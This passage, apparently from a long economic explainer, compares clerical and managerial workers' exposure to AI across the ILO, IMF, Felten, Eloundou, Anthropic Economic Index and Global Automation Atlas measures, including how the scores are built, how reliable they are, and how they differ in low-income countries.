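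The levels do not rank occupations by average exposure either. Car, taxi and van drivers have a mean of only 0.28 but are in level 1 because their task scores vary so much (σ = 0.23). Chief executives have a higher mean, 0.38, but are in none of the four levels. The means are therefore a better guide to how far apart clerks and managers are, while the levels are a better guide to whether a job has any tasks that software could largely do.

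### The gap between the major groups

Singulariki gives each major group's average score in 2025 and the change since 2023. The 2023 figures below are the 2025 scores minus that change, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Major group | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Clerical support workers | 0.63 | 0.54 | −0.09 |
| 2 Professionals | 0.37 | 0.38 | +0.01 |
| 1 Managers | 0.32 | 0.36 | +0.04 |
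| 3 Technicians and associate professionals | 0.36 | 0.34 | −0.02 |
| 5 Service and sales workers | 0.29 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| 8 Plant and machine operators, and assemblers | 0.21 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| 7 Craft and related trades workers | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.01 |
| 6 Skilled agricultural, forestry and fishery workers | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| 9 Elementary occupations | 0.14 | 0.15 | +0.01 |

Averaging the exposure scores in the ILO's own list of occupations gives the same 2025 figures, 0.54 for clerks and 0.36 for managers. Managers therefore score 0.18 below clerks, and they score above craft workers by about the same amount. These averages count every occupation equally, however many people work in it.

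The averages also conceal wide variation within each group. The table below counts the occupations of each group in each class.

| | Clerical support workers | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 0.70 (data entry clerks) | 0.47 (branch managers in finance and insurance) |
| Lowest mean | 0.37 (stock clerks; filing and copying clerks) | 0.22 (aquaculture and fisheries managers) |
| Level 4 | 8 | 0 |
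| Level 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Level 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimal exposure | 1 | 20 |
| Not exposed | 0 | 4 |
| All occupations | 29 | 30 |

Of the 29 clerical occupations, 21 score higher than every managerial one. The other eight include mail carriers, stock clerks, croupiers and debt collectors, whose work involves goods, cards or reluctant customers as well as records. The five managerial occupations in level 2 involve running bank and insurance branches, IT services, shops, sales departments and general administration. A debt collector (0.43) is about as exposed as a shop manager (0.44), although their groups are at opposite ends of the gradient.

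In poorer countries, it can be hard to tell whether a grocer counts as a manager or a shopkeeper. A coding mistake hardly changes the grocer's measured exposure, because shopkeepers score 0.43 and retail and wholesale managers 0.44, and both are in level 2. But it can change the measured gap between clerks and managers. In a country where most people coded as managers run shops, the average manager would score nearer 0.44 than 0.36, making the gap smaller.

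### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The gap between the average clerk's score and the average manager's fell by roughly two-fifths, from about 0.31 to 0.18. Lower clerical scores account for about two-thirds of the drop and higher managerial scores for the rest.

Many of the largest falls in score were in jobs that deal with the public. Scores fell by 0.19 for travel clerks, 0.16 for hotel receptionists and 0.14 for bank tellers. The score for typists fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and that for accounting and bookkeeping clerks from 0.69 to 0.64, while data entry clerks stayed at 0.70. Gmyrek and colleagues attribute the decline to overly optimistic scores in 2023. Tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments had scored as high as 0.9 that year, but two years of experience with the tools showed that people still had to do much of the work, even though the technology had improved.

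Scores rose for jobs that people already did mainly on computers. Web and multimedia developers went from 0.32 to 0.60, database designers from 0.38 to 0.57 and software developers from 0.34 to 0.53. Gmyrek and colleagues attribute this to improvements in language models, which by 2025 could handle images, audio and video and had begun to carry out tasks in several steps. Web developers are now in level 4 with payroll clerks, as are financial analysts, securities dealers, and credit and loans officers. The ILO expects such jobs to take on new tasks more readily than most, so level 4 may mean something different for a web developer than for a payroll clerk.

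Some managers' scores also rose sharply. Research and development managers went from 0.24 to 0.40, policy and planning managers from 0.22 to 0.36, and sales and marketing managers from 0.29 to 0.41. The administrative services manager's score rose from 0.33 to 0.42, and the gap between her score and the invoice clerk's shrank from 0.36 to 0.22.

It is hard to say how much of this narrowing is real, because the scoring method changed along with the technology. The 2023 scores come from one model, while the 2025 scores combine ratings from workers, experts and several models. Averaging many ratings tends to pull scores towards the middle, which could shrink the gap even if the technology had not changed. Separating the two causes would require scoring both years' tasks by the same method.

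Level 4 still contains eight clerical occupations and no managerial ones, even though the average scores of the two groups have moved closer together. This is partly because task scores vary much less within occupations in the 2025 index. With a smaller σ, a clerical job with a mean of 0.62 is more likely to have μ − σ above 0.5, and a managerial job with a mean of 0.38 is less likely to have μ + σ reach 0.5.

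### How reliable the scores are

The scores are people's and language models' estimates of what the technology can do. Half of the Polish respondents had never used generative AI, and for 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing similar work. Those who used the tools often gave higher scores. According to the ILO research brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), workers may misjudge a technology out of fear or unfamiliarity, and language models may overestimate their own abilities.

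Clerks and managers are also hard to compare because each group rated only its own tasks. Clerks were noticeably more likely to think that AI could replace them within five years, so a gap between the two sets of ratings could reflect differences between the people as well as between the jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues accept that the survey ratings are comparable only within a major group. The expert review helps because it covered tasks from every group, but the experts checked only about a fifth of the sample. Managerial work also seems to be the hardest to judge. When two language models settled differences between workers and experts, managers were the only major group for which the correlation between the two models' scores did not exceed 0.9.

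Clerks probably do rank above managers in exposure. GPT-4 scored clerks far higher in 2023, all three models from late 2024 gave them the most high scores, and they stayed ahead after the workers and experts gave their views. The size of the gap is much less certain, because one change of method and two years of progress together cut it by two-fifths.

The index also weights all of an occupation's tasks equally, because neither ISCO-08 nor the Polish classification records how much time each one takes. This hardly matters for the invoice clerk, since her tasks all have similar scores and any weighting would give an average near 0.64. It matters more for a shop manager, whose task scores vary twice as much (σ = 0.15). Her exposure depends on whether she spends the day on stock records or with staff and customers.

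Gmyrek and colleagues chose Poland partly because it lies between the richest countries and the emerging economies, but they think its good internet access and plentiful computers make it representative of the upper limit of automation potential. The task lists are also fixed, so they don't account for technology making a task unnecessary without performing it. The ILO's research brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work when offices stopped using typewriters, even though no machine took over the repairs. Similarly, if the building-materials firm and its customers linked their ordering systems, some of the invoice clerk's tasks would disappear even if AI couldn't do them.

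By late 2026, the scores' most obvious weakness is their age. They reflect the technology at the start of 2025, and AI agents have since become far more capable, as their results on the Remote Labor Index show. Software developers' score rose from 0.34 to 0.53, which shows how fast a score can move once the tools can handle an occupation's main tasks. Managers start from a lower score than clerks and have more room to rise, so an update could narrow the gap further. But a score of 1 means that no person takes part in the task, so managers' scores may stop rising well below 1 if someone still has to answer for budgets and dismissals.

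The ILO had not scored the tasks again by March 2026, when Gmyrek and colleagues still described the 2025 index as the most recent and used it for their own estimates. Rerunning the procedure with a newer model would not be enough to update the scores. The procedure has the model score new tasks in line with the bank of examples, so even a much better model would largely reproduce what people believed in early 2025. A proper update would need workers and experts to rate the tasks again after trying current tools.

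## Why do some measures rank managers as highly as clerks?

On the ILO's index, the average clerk scores 0.18 higher than the average manager. On some other well-known indices the two groups score about the same, and professional jobs are the most exposed. Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of exposure. Researchers find a clear gap between clerks and managers when they judge whether a machine could do the job in the worker's place, but little or none when they judge whether AI is relevant to the work at all, because both groups spend the day reading, writing and talking.

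### Three definitions of exposure

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, released in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017, covered computers in general. They asked machine learning experts to label some occupations as automatable or not over the next couple of decades, then trained a program on those labels to predict the answer for the remaining occupations from O*NET's descriptions. They expected automation to be hardest where a job needs dexterity, creativity or social intelligence. Managers depend on social intelligence more than invoice clerks do, so this definition tends to give clerks higher scores. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who converted several indices to one list of American occupations, report that office and administrative support was among the highest-scoring groups on Frey and Osborne's index and that data entry keyers scored 0.99 out of 1.

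Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, measured how far AI overlaps with the abilities that a job requires. They took ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 abilities from O*NET, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. People recruited online scored how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for example, scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten scores is its exposure, A. An occupation's score is the weighted average over its abilities:

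AIOE = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

where L is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and I is how important it is. AIOE stands for AI Occupational Exposure. The table below works through the formula with three abilities and invented numbers. Each weight is the ability's share of the total L × I.

| Ability | Exposure (A) | Weight for invoice clerk | Weight for administrative services manager | Weight for bricklayer |
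|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Oral expression | 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Physical strength | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Occupation's score | | 6.4 | 6.3 | 4.7 |

These measures score an occupation by how closely AI relates to the abilities it requires. Clerks read more and managers talk more, but AI relates closely to both abilities, so the two occupations have nearly equal scores. The measures separate office workers from bricklayers but hardly separate office workers from one another. They also count an ability as exposed whether AI would replace the worker or help her.

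Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) counted a task as exposed if access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. Drafting a progress report is therefore exposed if a manager can do it in half the time with the model, and so is processing invoices if the model can do it without a clerk.

| | What the researchers judged | Correlation with wages | Examples of top-scoring occupations |
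|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whether computers could take over the whole occupation | −0.56 | Data entry keyers, telemarketers, tax preparers (all 0.99) |
| Felten and colleagues | How far AI overlaps with the abilities the job needs | +0.54 | Genetic counsellors (1.53), actuaries (1.52), procurement clerks (1.49) |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could halve the time a task takes | +0.42 | Survey researchers (0.84), interpreters and translators (0.82) |

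The measures use different scales, so only their rankings of occupations can be compared. Felten and colleagues' index ranks procurement clerks next to actuaries, which shows how little it depends on occupational level.

The correlations between exposure and wages come from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. An index can correlate positively with wages even if it ranks clerks above managers, because many poorly paid manual jobs score low. The ILO's 2023 index, for example, has a correlation of 0.28, although clerks are by far its most exposed group. Exposure also stops rising with wages near the top. Eloundou and colleagues found that it dips slightly among the best-paid occupations. The think tank ISIS Malaysia (2025), which estimated how many tasks generative AI could take over from Malaysian workers, found that exposure levels off or falls at the highest wages.

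Nurski (2025), in *AI @ work*, a presentation for the Brussels think tank CEPS, distinguishes measures based on abilities from those based on tasks. Felten and colleagues' index uses abilities, while the ILO's and Eloundou and colleagues' use tasks. Almost every office job, whether clerical or managerial, uses the same general abilities, but tasks are specific enough to distinguish calculating a bill from settling a dispute over it. The EU's Joint Research Centre (2025) likewise linked AI research to occupations through cognitive abilities as well as tasks, and engineers, teachers and administration professionals, a group that includes policymakers, ranked highest.

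The ILO's research brief lists the occupations that rank highest and lowest on several indices, and managers appear at both ends. Managers and chief executives are among the most exposed in Georgieff and Hyee's 2021 AI index, which covers 23 countries. Top executives and office supervisors are among the least at risk in Lassébie and Quintini's 2022 AI index, which covers 37 countries.

When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues rescaled their exposure indices and averaged them, office and administrative support was among the most exposed groups, together with business and finance, computing and sales. Data entry keyers scored highest at 0.76, followed by atmospheric scientists and credit analysts at 0.75. The average combines judgements about replacing workers with judgements about helping them, so a high score does not show which of the two to expect.

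### The IMF's complementarity score

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to separate the two meanings. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, started from Felten and colleagues' index and found managers as highly exposed as clerks. They then gave each occupation a second score, θ (theta), for complementarity, meaning how likely people are to use AI in support of the worker rather than in her place. They discounted exposure by this score:

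C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

The lowest score of any occupation, θ_min, is 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand, whose exposure is therefore unchanged. The highest θ is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, so the formula removes at most 47% of an occupation's exposure.

Pizzinelli and colleagues calculated θ from O*NET's ratings of the conditions in which people work. They grouped 11 of its 57 "work contexts", plus the amount of preparation an occupation requires, into six components, each scored from 0 to 100. θ is the average of the six divided by 100. The scores in the last two columns are invented for illustration.

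| Component | What goes into it | Invoice clerk | Administrative services manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions, public speaking | 60 | 70 |
| Responsibility | For other workers' results, for others' health and safety | 40 | 60 |
| Physical conditions | Working outdoors, physical closeness to other people | 35 | 35 |
| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom to decide, frequency of decisions | 65 | 70 |
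| Routine (reversed) | Low degree of automation, unstructured work | 60 | 75 |
| Skills | Education, training and experience required | 40 | 80 |
| θ | Average of the six, divided by 100 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

With the exposure scores from the earlier example, the clerk's adjusted exposure is 6.4 × (1 − 0.19) = 5.18 and the manager's is 6.3 × (1 − 0.34) = 4.16. The adjustment widens the clerk's lead from 0.1 to about 1.0. The manager would now need about 25% more exposure to overtake the clerk, compared with 2% before the adjustment.

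The real scores follow the same pattern. After Pizzinelli and colleagues apply the discount, clerical workers have the highest exposure of any major group, and managers and professionals rank lower than before. Routine jobs account for 14% of American workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations before the discount and 69% after it.

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to a wider audience. The IMF (2024) summarised the result by saying that about 40% of workers worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, are in high-exposure occupations. An occupation counts as high-exposure if it scores above the median occupation, so these shares depend on which occupations employ the most workers and are weak evidence of how much AI can do. Pizzinelli and colleagues had warned that the index ranks occupations and cannot be used to estimate the total number of exposed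 workers.

Statistics Canada applied the method to the 2021 census in *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (2024). The table gives the percentage of employees in each class, where "high" again means above the median.

| Occupational group | High exposure, low complementarity | High exposure, high complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
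| Management | 6 | 87 | 7 |
| Administrative (finance, insurance and business) | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Office support and coordination | 76 | 0 | 24 |
| Sales and service supervisors | 19 | 27 | 54 |
| Business and finance professionals | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer and information systems professionals | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The method separates clerks from managers almost completely, but it also puts every business and finance professional in the same class as the clerks. Low complementarity is therefore not specific to clerical work. It also does not follow occupational level, since these professionals rank above clerks in most offices.

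### How much depends on the choices

Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the work contexts by their own judgement, and they tested the choice by leaving out one component at a time. Across all occupations, complementarity (θ) has a weak positive correlation with exposure, 0.17. The correlation falls only to 0.13 without the routine component, but to −0.21 without skills. More exposed occupations then tend to be less complementary, so whether highly exposed jobs look protected depends heavily on whether education counts as protection.

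Some measures count length of training because occupations with long training can teach people to work with AI. This is plausible, but long training also makes workers expensive, which gives employers more reason to replace them.

When Pizzinelli and colleagues leave out skills, professionals are the only major group whose rank changes much, and managers stay in the top half. In the invented example, leaving out skills and keeping θ_min at 0.31 gives the clerk a θ of 0.52 and the manager 0.62. The gap between their adjusted exposures shrinks from 1.0 to 0.7.

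The remaining difference between managers and clerks may partly be a matter of definition. O*NET asks how responsible workers are for other workers' results, which is close to asking whether they are managers. It also asks how often they make decisions that affect other people, money or the organisation's reputation. Managers score high on both questions because supervising people and making such decisions are part of their job. The scores support the claim that managers' work differs from clerks' work, but they are weaker evidence that this difference will keep AI from taking over managers' work.

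The size of the gap also depends on how strongly the researchers apply the discount. Pizzinelli and colleagues include a version with a weight w between 0 and 1:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − w × (θ − θ_min))

The discount applies in full at w = 1 and disappears at w = 0. For two occupations with the same exposure E, the gap after the adjustment is E × w × (the difference in θ), so halving w halves the gap. In the example, the clerk scores 5.79 and the manager 5.23 at w = 0.5, a gap of about 0.6.

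Pizzinelli and colleagues tried w = 0.5 to see how it affected differences between countries, but they did not estimate w. They suggest that it might start high, while societies are cautious and the technology is immature, and fall as people come to trust the technology. Because the study's data don't determine w at any date, the formula gives the direction of the gradient more reliably than its size.

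In Canada, nearly all occupations have an unadjusted exposure between 5 and 7, so the highest of these scores is about 1.4 times the lowest. The discount based on θ can almost halve a score, so an office job's final rank depends more on θ than on the overlap with AI that the index was designed to measure.

### Protection or description?

IMF slides call complementarity "shielding" and describe clerical workers as having high exposure and low shielding. The term suggests that high complementarity (θ) will save jobs, but Pizzinelli and colleagues cover a single year and do not compare θ with later changes in employment. They also note that workers in complementary occupations who cannot use AI may lose out even if demand for the occupation grows.

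θ does badly in a rough check against the Canadian figures. Computer and information systems professionals are all in the class with high exposure and low complementarity, yet their number grew by 39% between 2016 and 2021, the fastest growth of the 28 groups. Those years came before ChatGPT, so the comparison cannot show how current software affects such workers, but it does show that demand for an occupation can outweigh its complementarity score.

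The best argument that managers are protected is that they bear responsibility. Two of the six components, responsibility and criticality, describe work in which mistakes are serious and somebody has to answer for other people's results. This is close to Gan's argument that part of evaluation stays with people, and it has the same limit, because a high θ might keep a person in the job without preserving the number of jobs.

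The other components are less reliable. The communication component depends on the assumption that people will still prefer to deal with a person, and the routine component on the assumption that AI will struggle with unstructured work. The second assumption has held up poorly, as Gan's 2026 figures on routine work show. Felten and colleagues also designed their index for "narrow" AI, which finds patterns and makes predictions, and left out software that acts on its own, such as the AI agents companies now use.

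θ is therefore best read as a description of how people work now. Where a high score reflects responsibility, there is a reason to expect it to slow automation. Where it reflects long training or unstructured work, that reason is weak.

### What people hand over to AI

Records of how people use AI avoid some of this guesswork. Since 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, which describes how people use its Claude models. The company calls a conversation "automation" if the user hands over a task with little further input, and "augmentation" if the user works on it with Claude, for example by learning, revising or asking for feedback. These terms differ from automation potential and augmentation potential because they describe single conversations, and a job can involve many automated conversations and still need the worker.

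In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of use in the Claude app. Companies use the interface to build Claude into their own software, and office and administrative tasks make up a larger share of use there than in the app. In the January 2026 report, just over half of conversations in the app were classed as augmentation, while most use of the interface was still automation.

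This pattern fits the gradient, because clerical tasks are more common where people delegate more. The evidence is indirect, however, because coding is also more common in the interface and the 77% covers all kinds of business tasks. If companies mainly automate coding, the figure is weak evidence about clerical work such as invoicing.

Anthropic (June 2026) provides better evidence on occupational level. It matched each work conversation to the occupation that usually does the task, then compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. Users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about the better-paid work, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn. Anthropic concludes that this looks more like augmentation than displacement, because people stay involved in the most valuable tasks. But longer conversations might simply mean that the tasks are harder, and a person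 who takes twenty turns to get a budget right may need only five next year.

Whether people do a task with AI or delegate it depends partly on the product they use. When people write a blog post or article in Claude's chat and office tools, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, where the model works more independently, the median session that produces a blog post or article has one human prompt, although the requests are similar. A classification of tasks or occupations cannot capture this difference, and the split between automation and augmentation could shift quickly as companies adopt agents.

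Managers use Claude heavily but seldom for management tasks. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, 23% gave management as their occupation, compared with 7% of American workers, yet management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. The respondents are frequent Claude users and do not represent managers in general. Many said AI cannot exercise judgement or manage people, which is consistent with managers keeping the work that carries responsibility and handing over the rest.

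Some of the work managers hand over to AI may once have been done by clerks. Anthropic classifies a session by its task, regardless of the user's job. If an office manager at a building-materials firm has Claude prepare the bills, the session counts as clerical use of AI, and the invoice clerk who used to prepare them does not appear in the data.

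## Does the gap between clerks and managers appear in low- and middle-income countries?

Many studies cannot show whether the gap exists in poorer countries, because the researchers gave each occupation one exposure score and used it everywhere. An invoice clerk scores 0.64 in both Poland and Mali, and an administrative services manager scores 0.42 in both, so the gap in Mali is an assumption. A 2026 project offers a better test because it scores the same task separately for each country, although a language model produced all the scores. Some older evidence comes from surveys that asked workers in middle-income countries what they do at work.

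### One score for every country

*Disruption without Dividend?*, by Gmyrek and colleagues, applies the ILO's 2025 index to 135 countries, which have 67% of the world's workers. For about 50 of these countries, it uses survey records of individual workers and, where the occupation codes are detailed enough, gives each worker the exact score of her occupation. For the rest, it has only employment totals for broader groups of occupations. Group 43, for example, contains invoice clerks, who score 0.64, and stock clerks, who score 0.37, so its average depends on how many of each a country has. The paper therefore uses the group's average from a similar country, matched on occupations, internet use, region, income per person and population.

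Clerical support workers are the group most exposed at levels 3 and 4, where automation is the main risk, with professionals a distant second. Managers, technicians, and service and sales workers are mainly in levels 1 and 2, which lean more towards augmentation. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, plant and machine operators are also prominent in levels 1 and 2, largely because many people there work as drivers.

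This is the usual gradient, but it would have appeared whatever clerks and managers in those countries actually did. The average score of a group g in country c is

Ē(g, c) = Σ s(j, g, c) × E(j)

where E(j) is the score of occupation j and s(j, g, c) is that occupation's share of the group's workers in the country. Only s differs between countries. The measured gap can therefore change only if the mix of jobs inside the two groups changes. The table shows how much that can matter, using the ILO's scores and two invented countries.

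| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Half data entry clerks (0.70), half accounting clerks (0.64) | Half general office clerks (0.60), half stock clerks (0.37) |
| Clerks' average | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Managers | Half administrative services managers (0.42), half managing directors (0.38) | All shop managers (0.44) |
| Managers' average | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gap | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Every occupation has the same score in both countries, so the near absence of a gap in Country B comes from its mix of jobs. A study that uses fixed scores could find a gap this small without showing that software does less of a clerk's work there. Where Gmyrek and colleagues used another country's average for a group, even the mix of jobs partly reflects that other country.

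The choice of index matters as much as the mix. Procurement clerks score about as high as actuaries on Felten and colleagues' index, so applying it to Mali would show little or no gap, again because of how the index is built. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a review by the think tank CEPS, which covered twelve indices and found that studies of generative AI agree that clerical, professional and managerial jobs are the most exposed. Most of those studies use American job descriptions.

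A fixed-score study can show who holds the exposed jobs. In ten Latin American and six West African countries, Gmyrek and colleagues compared the household income or spending of people in each two-digit occupation with the national median. Occupations below the median, including drivers, sales workers and handicraft workers, were exposed only at level 1. Occupations at levels 3 and 4 were mostly close to the median or above it. So clerks in Senegal or Peru are junior to their managers but generally not poor by local standards, and the whole exposure gradient lies in the middle and upper part of the income distribution.

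Using surveys of what workers do, Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that fixed scores overstate exposure in poorer countries.

### Scores that change with the country

In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) let a task's score differ between countries. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google language model, label 18,797 O*NET tasks for each of 124 economies, one task and one country at a time. This produced about 2.3 million labels, covering economies with about 99% of the world's population.

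The instructions asked about ordinary workplaces in the named country around 2026. They told the model to ignore leading-edge firms, isolated pilots, and special systems that donors or vendors had set up. The model then rated the task from 0 to 3:

- 0 means that technology could not credibly reduce the labour the task takes.
- 1 means that technology may help the worker but would not materially reduce her labour.
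- 2 means that technology could take over a meaningful part of the task, while people remain central.
- 3 means that technology could take over a large share of it.

Garg and colleagues count a task as exposed if it scores 2 or 3. Their definition is narrower than the ILO's because the technology has to be cheap and reliable enough for a typical employer to use less labour, but broader in covering robots and ordinary software as well as AI. The model also recorded whether technology would mainly substitute for the worker in each exposed task, mainly augment her, or do either, depending on how the firm organises the work.

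To get from tasks to occupations, Garg and colleagues averaged twice:

E(o) = Σ w(t, o) × E(t) and E(k) = Σ m(o, k) × E(o)

Here E(t) is the label of task t, w(t, o) is the task's weight in American occupation o, and m(o, k) is the weight of that occupation in ISCO-08 group k. The weights are the same in every country. Countries differ in their mix of jobs in the ILO study and in their task labels in the Atlas, which still bases the tasks in each job on American occupations.

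Taking country context into account removes the securities trader's exposure in Burundi but not the invoice clerk's. For calculating costs for billings or commissions, the model's explanation was that business software does this routinely in Saudi Arabia and that standard software could do it in Burundi too. For buying and selling securities for investment dealers, its explanation was that algorithms have largely displaced people from routine trading in Australia, but that Burundi lacks the electronic markets that automation would need.

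The share of tasks that are exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the labels are "exposed" under American conditions but "not exposed" locally, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. A study that applied American scores unchanged would count all of those tasks as exposed.

### Clerks and managers in four income groups

The table gives exposed shares from the supplement to the Atlas for the clerical and managerial two-digit ISCO-08 groups, with two others for comparison. The exposed share is the percentage of a group's tasks that score 2 or 3.

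| ISCO-08 group | Low income | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 56 | 78 | 88 | 92 |
| Numerical and recording clerks (includes invoice clerks) | 38 | 65 | 79 | 86 |
| Other clerical support workers | 38 | 62 | 77 | 84 |
| Customer services clerks | 37 | 61 | 74 | 81 |
| Business and administration associate professionals (includes office supervisors) | 27 | 53 | 68 | 76 |
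| Hospitality, retail and other services managers | 19 | 40 | 55 | 65 |
| Administrative and commercial managers | 17 | 40 | 55 | 64 |
| Production and specialised services managers | 16 | 38 | 54 | 64 |
| Chief executives and senior officials | 10 | 22 | 34 | 41 |
| Stationary plant operators | 15 | 39 | 60 | 71 |

In every column, the four clerical groups are the most exposed of all the occupational groups, and each is at least 16 points more exposed than any managerial group. By this measure, the gap between clerks and managers exists in low-income countries.

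The size of the gap between clerks and managers hardly depends on a country's income. In low-income countries, a simple average across four clerical and four managerial groups puts the share of exposed tasks at 42% for clerks and 16% for managers, a gap of 27 points when calculated before rounding. The gap is 32 points in lower-middle-income countries, 30 in upper-middle-income ones and 27 in high-income ones. Gaps in percentage points can mislead when shares are close to 0% or 100%, because there is less room for a difference, but comparing odds avoids this problem. In low-income countries, clerks have 0.73 exposed tasks for every unexposed one and managers have 0.18, so the clerks' odds are 4.0 times the managers'. In high-income countries, the odds are 6.0 for clerks and 1.4 for managers, a ratio of 4.3.

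The fall from clerk to manager is also more even than in the ILO's index, where nearly all of it comes between clerk and supervisor. In low-income countries, the figures are 38% for the group that includes invoice clerks, 27% for the one that includes office supervisors and 17% for the one that includes administrative services managers. These are averages of large groups, however, and the middle one also includes insurance agents and purchasing officers.

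The ranking of other jobs changes more. Garg and colleagues ranked 923 occupations by exposure in each country and calculated each ranking's correlation with the American one, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The median correlation is 0.95 among high-income countries and 0.76 among low-income ones. On average, 7.0 of the ten most exposed occupations in the United States are also in the top ten in high-income countries, compared with 4.6 in low-income countries.

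Much of this reshuffling seems to involve machinery rather than office work. Plant operators have slightly lower exposure than administrative managers in low-income countries but higher exposure in upper-middle- and high-income ones, where factories can afford the equipment. Robots and other machines account for roughly 5% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and 25% in the richest. In poor countries, the Atlas also agrees more closely with measures of exposure to language models, perhaps because fewer manual tasks are exposed to machines and office work makes up more of the exposed tasks. Its correlation with one of Eloundou and colleagues' scores is 0.59 in Rwanda and 0.08 in Japan.

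Garg and colleagues also split the variation in exposure across all countries and occupations into three parts. The occupation accounts for 48.8% of it, the country for 43.9%, and particular combinations of the two for 7.3%. If countries differed only in their general level of exposure, the last part would be zero. Scores fixed across countries therefore miss a great deal about how exposed a poor country's jobs are, but much less about how those jobs rank.

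### Substitution by ordinary software

The exposed shares include tasks in which technology would only help the worker. For the occupations where substitution is greatest, the supplement separates these tasks from those in which technology would replace the worker. Billing and posting clerks, the American occupation closest to the invoice clerk, are among the top three in every income group. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third.

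| Income group | Exposed tasks | Share of these where substitution dominates | Substitution as a share of all tasks | Exposed tasks that need AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69% | 78% | 54% | 10% |
| Lower-middle | 89% | 74% | 66% | 31% |
| Upper-middle | 95% | 80% | 76% | 45% |
| High | 95% | 86% | 82% | 65% |

In low-income countries, technology could replace billing clerks in just over half of their tasks, so their jobs have automation potential, but much less than in rich countries. The same pattern holds for bank tellers and payroll clerks. No managerial occupation ranks among the top three for substitution or augmentation in any income group.

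The last column shows that in rich countries, most of the technology that could replace a billing clerk relies on AI. In low-income countries, nine-tenths of a billing clerk's exposure comes from software that follows fixed rules, such as an accounting package. The routine-task theory therefore still explains most of the exposure there, and an index of generative AI alone, such as the ILO's, covers only a small part of it.

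Rule-following software can be relevant to the poorest economies without being better for workers. In the low-income countries of sub-Saharan Africa, it mainly substitutes for workers in 44% of exposed tasks and mainly augments their work in 6%, and it could have either effect in the remaining half. In the high-income countries of Europe and Central Asia, the shares are 37% for substitution and 10% for augmentation.

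### How far the labels can be trusted

A language model made all of these labels, and nobody has compared them with what clerks and managers in a country such as Burundi could hand over to software. Garg and colleagues leave checks against local evidence for later research, but they did run several indirect tests.

Garg and colleagues first tested whether the labels help to predict the technology that firms use. A World Bank survey recorded how firms in 12 countries, including Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, India and Kenya, carry out common business functions, from manual methods to specialised digital systems. They predicted each country's results from a model fitted to the others, once with the same industry scores everywhere and once with scores for each country. The country scores cut the typical error by 12.6% and predicted better than the shared scores in 11 of the 12 countries.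 In a similar test on European firms' use of AI, adding the country scores improved the predictions in 19 of 23 countries.

These results support the general level of exposure that the Atlas assigns to each country, but they provide little evidence about the difference between clerks and managers. Once Garg and colleagues removed the average differences between countries, industries and business functions, the country scores explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation in the World Bank data. The labels reflect that Ethiopian firms use simpler technology than Korean ones, but this test provides no evidence that they identify which activities lag most.

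Records of Claude use come closer to answering the question because they cover the same work activities in 95 countries. People in a country used Claude relatively more for activities that the Atlas rates as more exposed there. The link was very weak for single tasks, where a rise of one standard deviation in exposure went with a rise of 0.02 standard deviations in relative use. For broad types of activity, the rise was 0.19 standard deviations.

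As another check, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini labelled about 18,000 tasks using the same instructions but without a specified country. It agreed with the original model on whether a task was exposed in 75.1% of cases, and its rating was within one point of the original in 95.0%. The two models agreed only 48.5% of the time on whether exposed tasks would involve substitution, augmentation or both. That distinction determines whether a job has automation potential, so the exposed shares in the larger table above are more reliable than the substitution figures for billing clerks.

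Two models can also share a mistake, since both may reproduce economists' old descriptions of clerical work, as GPT-4 may have done for the ILO in 2023. If the model behind the Atlas uses one general ranking of tasks and applies a uniform discount for poorer countries, clerks' odds of exposure would be a steady multiple of managers' odds, regardless of local conditions. The ratios of clerks' odds to managers' odds in the four country groups, from poorest to richest, are 4.0, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.3. These similar ratios could mean that the gap really is much the same everywhere, but a uniform discount would also produce them. Only observations of real clerks and managers could distinguish these explanations.

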